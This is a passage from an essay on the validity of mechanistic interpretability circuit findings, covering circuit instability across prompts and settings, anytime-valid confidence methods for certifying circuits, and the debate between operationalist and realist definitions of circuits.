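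The instability starts with the effects of individual edges, which vary across prompts. When the researchers computed the exact effect of ablating an edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore noisy. The final step keeps only the top edges, so small differences in the averages produce different circuits.

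Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On the later-year task in one Llama model, changing how the method averaged scores and which ablation it used gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. An even lower overlap on IOI, 0.071, is poor evidence that working circuits are unstable, because all the IOI circuits in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

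Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average was only 0.561. This also affects how to interpret the framework's threshold for agreement between methods. If a method's circuits overlap with one another by only 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 with another method may be close to the most one could expect. *Construct Validity* does not adjust for this, although psychologists routinely allow for a test's reliability when they interpret its correlations.

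Some groups now include stability in their checks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool for auditing claims to have found a minimal circuit. A toy explanation of IOI passed most of the tool's checks but failed the two on stability, which cover different starting points and different ways of breaking ties. Méloux and colleagues point out that such failures don't prove that a model has several circuits for a task, because more prompts or a better approximation might remove the variation.

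### If every weight is visible

Some claims about circuits involve no hidden attribute for validity theory to deal with. Psychologists have to infer intelligence from behaviour, but researchers can read every weight and activation in a network. They can calculate, for example, which of two tokens a circuit scores higher on a list of prompts when everything else in the network is set to zero.

Labels such as "name mover" go beyond what we observe. In an example from the *Philosophy of Science* page, we can observe a head's attention pattern on IOI prompts, but calling the head a name mover also makes a claim about its role in the computation and suggests what it would do elsewhere. Full access to a network doesn't settle such questions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues had full access to their small XOR network in 2025 and still found many alignments that fitted perfectly. To choose among them,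 they needed either a further test to distinguish them or a reason to prefer one description.

Full access to a network gives researchers much better evidence than a psychologist has. They can repeat a test without the network learning from it, intervene on any component, and check a label against the weights. They can also usually work out where two explanations of a network would disagree and run that experiment, whereas a psychologist often can't tell whether two explanations differ in anything that happens inside a person.

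### Exploring before specifying

Another objection is that nobody can write a good specification without exploring the model first. Wang and colleagues did not set out to find heads that lower the right name's logit, so a plan written on the first day would have left those heads out. That is a good reason to explore, but not to count the exploratory results as a test. A researcher can explore on one set of prompts, write the specification, and then test it on fresh prompts, as Somani did in the later rounds of the quote-circuit search. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its researchers checked that their tasks and measurements were workable on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then designed the experiment on one with 7 billion. They stopped that second stage before its planned causal test because the model's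 behaviour had not met a strict criterion.

Even with fresh prompts, researchers like to watch the results arrive, stop when they seem clear, and look for more failures like the ones they have seen. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method that remains valid under this kind of monitoring. The researcher first defines the score as an average over declared distributions of inputs and interventions. After each test, the method gives a range for the true average. With at least 95% probability, all of these ranges contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time.

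The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. Test n receives

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

These shares add up to 0.05 over all n. For scores between 0 and 1, the range after n tests is the observed average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

After 2,000 tests this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type with n fixed in advance, so allowing early stopping more than doubles the width.

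A second version is much more efficient. It uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the true average is not, say, 0.90. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out 0.90 if the money reaches $20, and it tests every other possible value the same way. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, it rules out wrong values quickly. Asiaee tested IOI circuits by restoring their heads' activations in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small. After 2,000 prompts, the range of values not ruled out was about ±0.005.

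| Circuit | Average recovery | Prompts needed to establish 90% | Prompts needed to establish 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

These percentages also depend on how Asiaee handled out-of-range scores. The method needs bounded scores, so Asiaee counted any recovery above 100% as 100% and any below zero as zero. This rule hides extreme cases like those Miller and colleagues had found for the IOI circuit, where individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

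The method also lets researchers concentrate their tests on likely failures without changing the claim. If one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the declared distribution but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one-tenth. In Asiaee's experiments, concentrating the tests this way helped find failures, but it could slow down certifying a circuit that was already good.

The guarantee covers one claim that the researcher fixed in advance. Someone who tests ten circuits and reports the best has to correct for that selection, for example by giving each test a tenth of the allowed error. The result also depends on the declared distribution. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of an image network and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance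 of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method cannot show whether a measure captures the mechanism, so researchers still have to defend that step.

### A new circuit for every ablation

Researchers could avoid the step by adopting strict operationalism, which defines a circuit as whatever a stated procedure returns. Zero ablation and mean ablation would then define different circuits, and Mahale's grid would contain 7,561 concepts, one for each specification that produced a circuit.

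Operationalism has advantages. Under it, scores of 87% and of more than 100% for "the IOI circuit" don't conflict, because they measure different things. A theorem about a circuit applies to exactly the object it describes, so no further claim needs defending. Operationalism also correctly explains why three circuit-finding methods seemed to fail on the benchmark built on compiled models, which defined its true circuits with a different ablation.

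Strict operationalism has the same drawbacks for circuits as for intelligence tests. It implies that no procedure can be wrong, so a strict operationalist could not say that the fast method Hanna and colleagues tested had undervalued an important edge, only that it defines a different circuit. Results obtained under zero ablation also would not apply to mean ablation or to the intact model, which most people want to understand.

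This position is hard to hold consistently. Makou and colleagues define "circuit" operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial share of the model's performance, and say that the definition intentionally depends on the method. But their main finding is that many different circuits carry out the same computation. To claim this, they need a concept of the computation that does not depend on how the circuit was found.

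Mechanistic Validity prefers what it calls moderate realism, the view that circuits are real structures and methods are fallible ways of detecting them. If two methods disagree, that is evidence that at least one is wrong. This view gives researchers a reason to look for better methods, but it assumes that there is one structure to detect. Jiang and Zhang's two sets of heads and the many alignments in the XOR network suggest that this assumption is sometimes false.

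Researchers can use both views if they give each its own kind of name. A proof can be about "the zero-ablation circuit for choosing between two quotation marks on these 1,280 prompts", which is an operational name and needs no defence. "The model's mechanism for closing quotation marks" is a realist name, and researchers should use it only after methods with different assumptions agree and somebody has tested the intact model. Operational names are clumsy, and few circuits found so far would qualify for realist ones.
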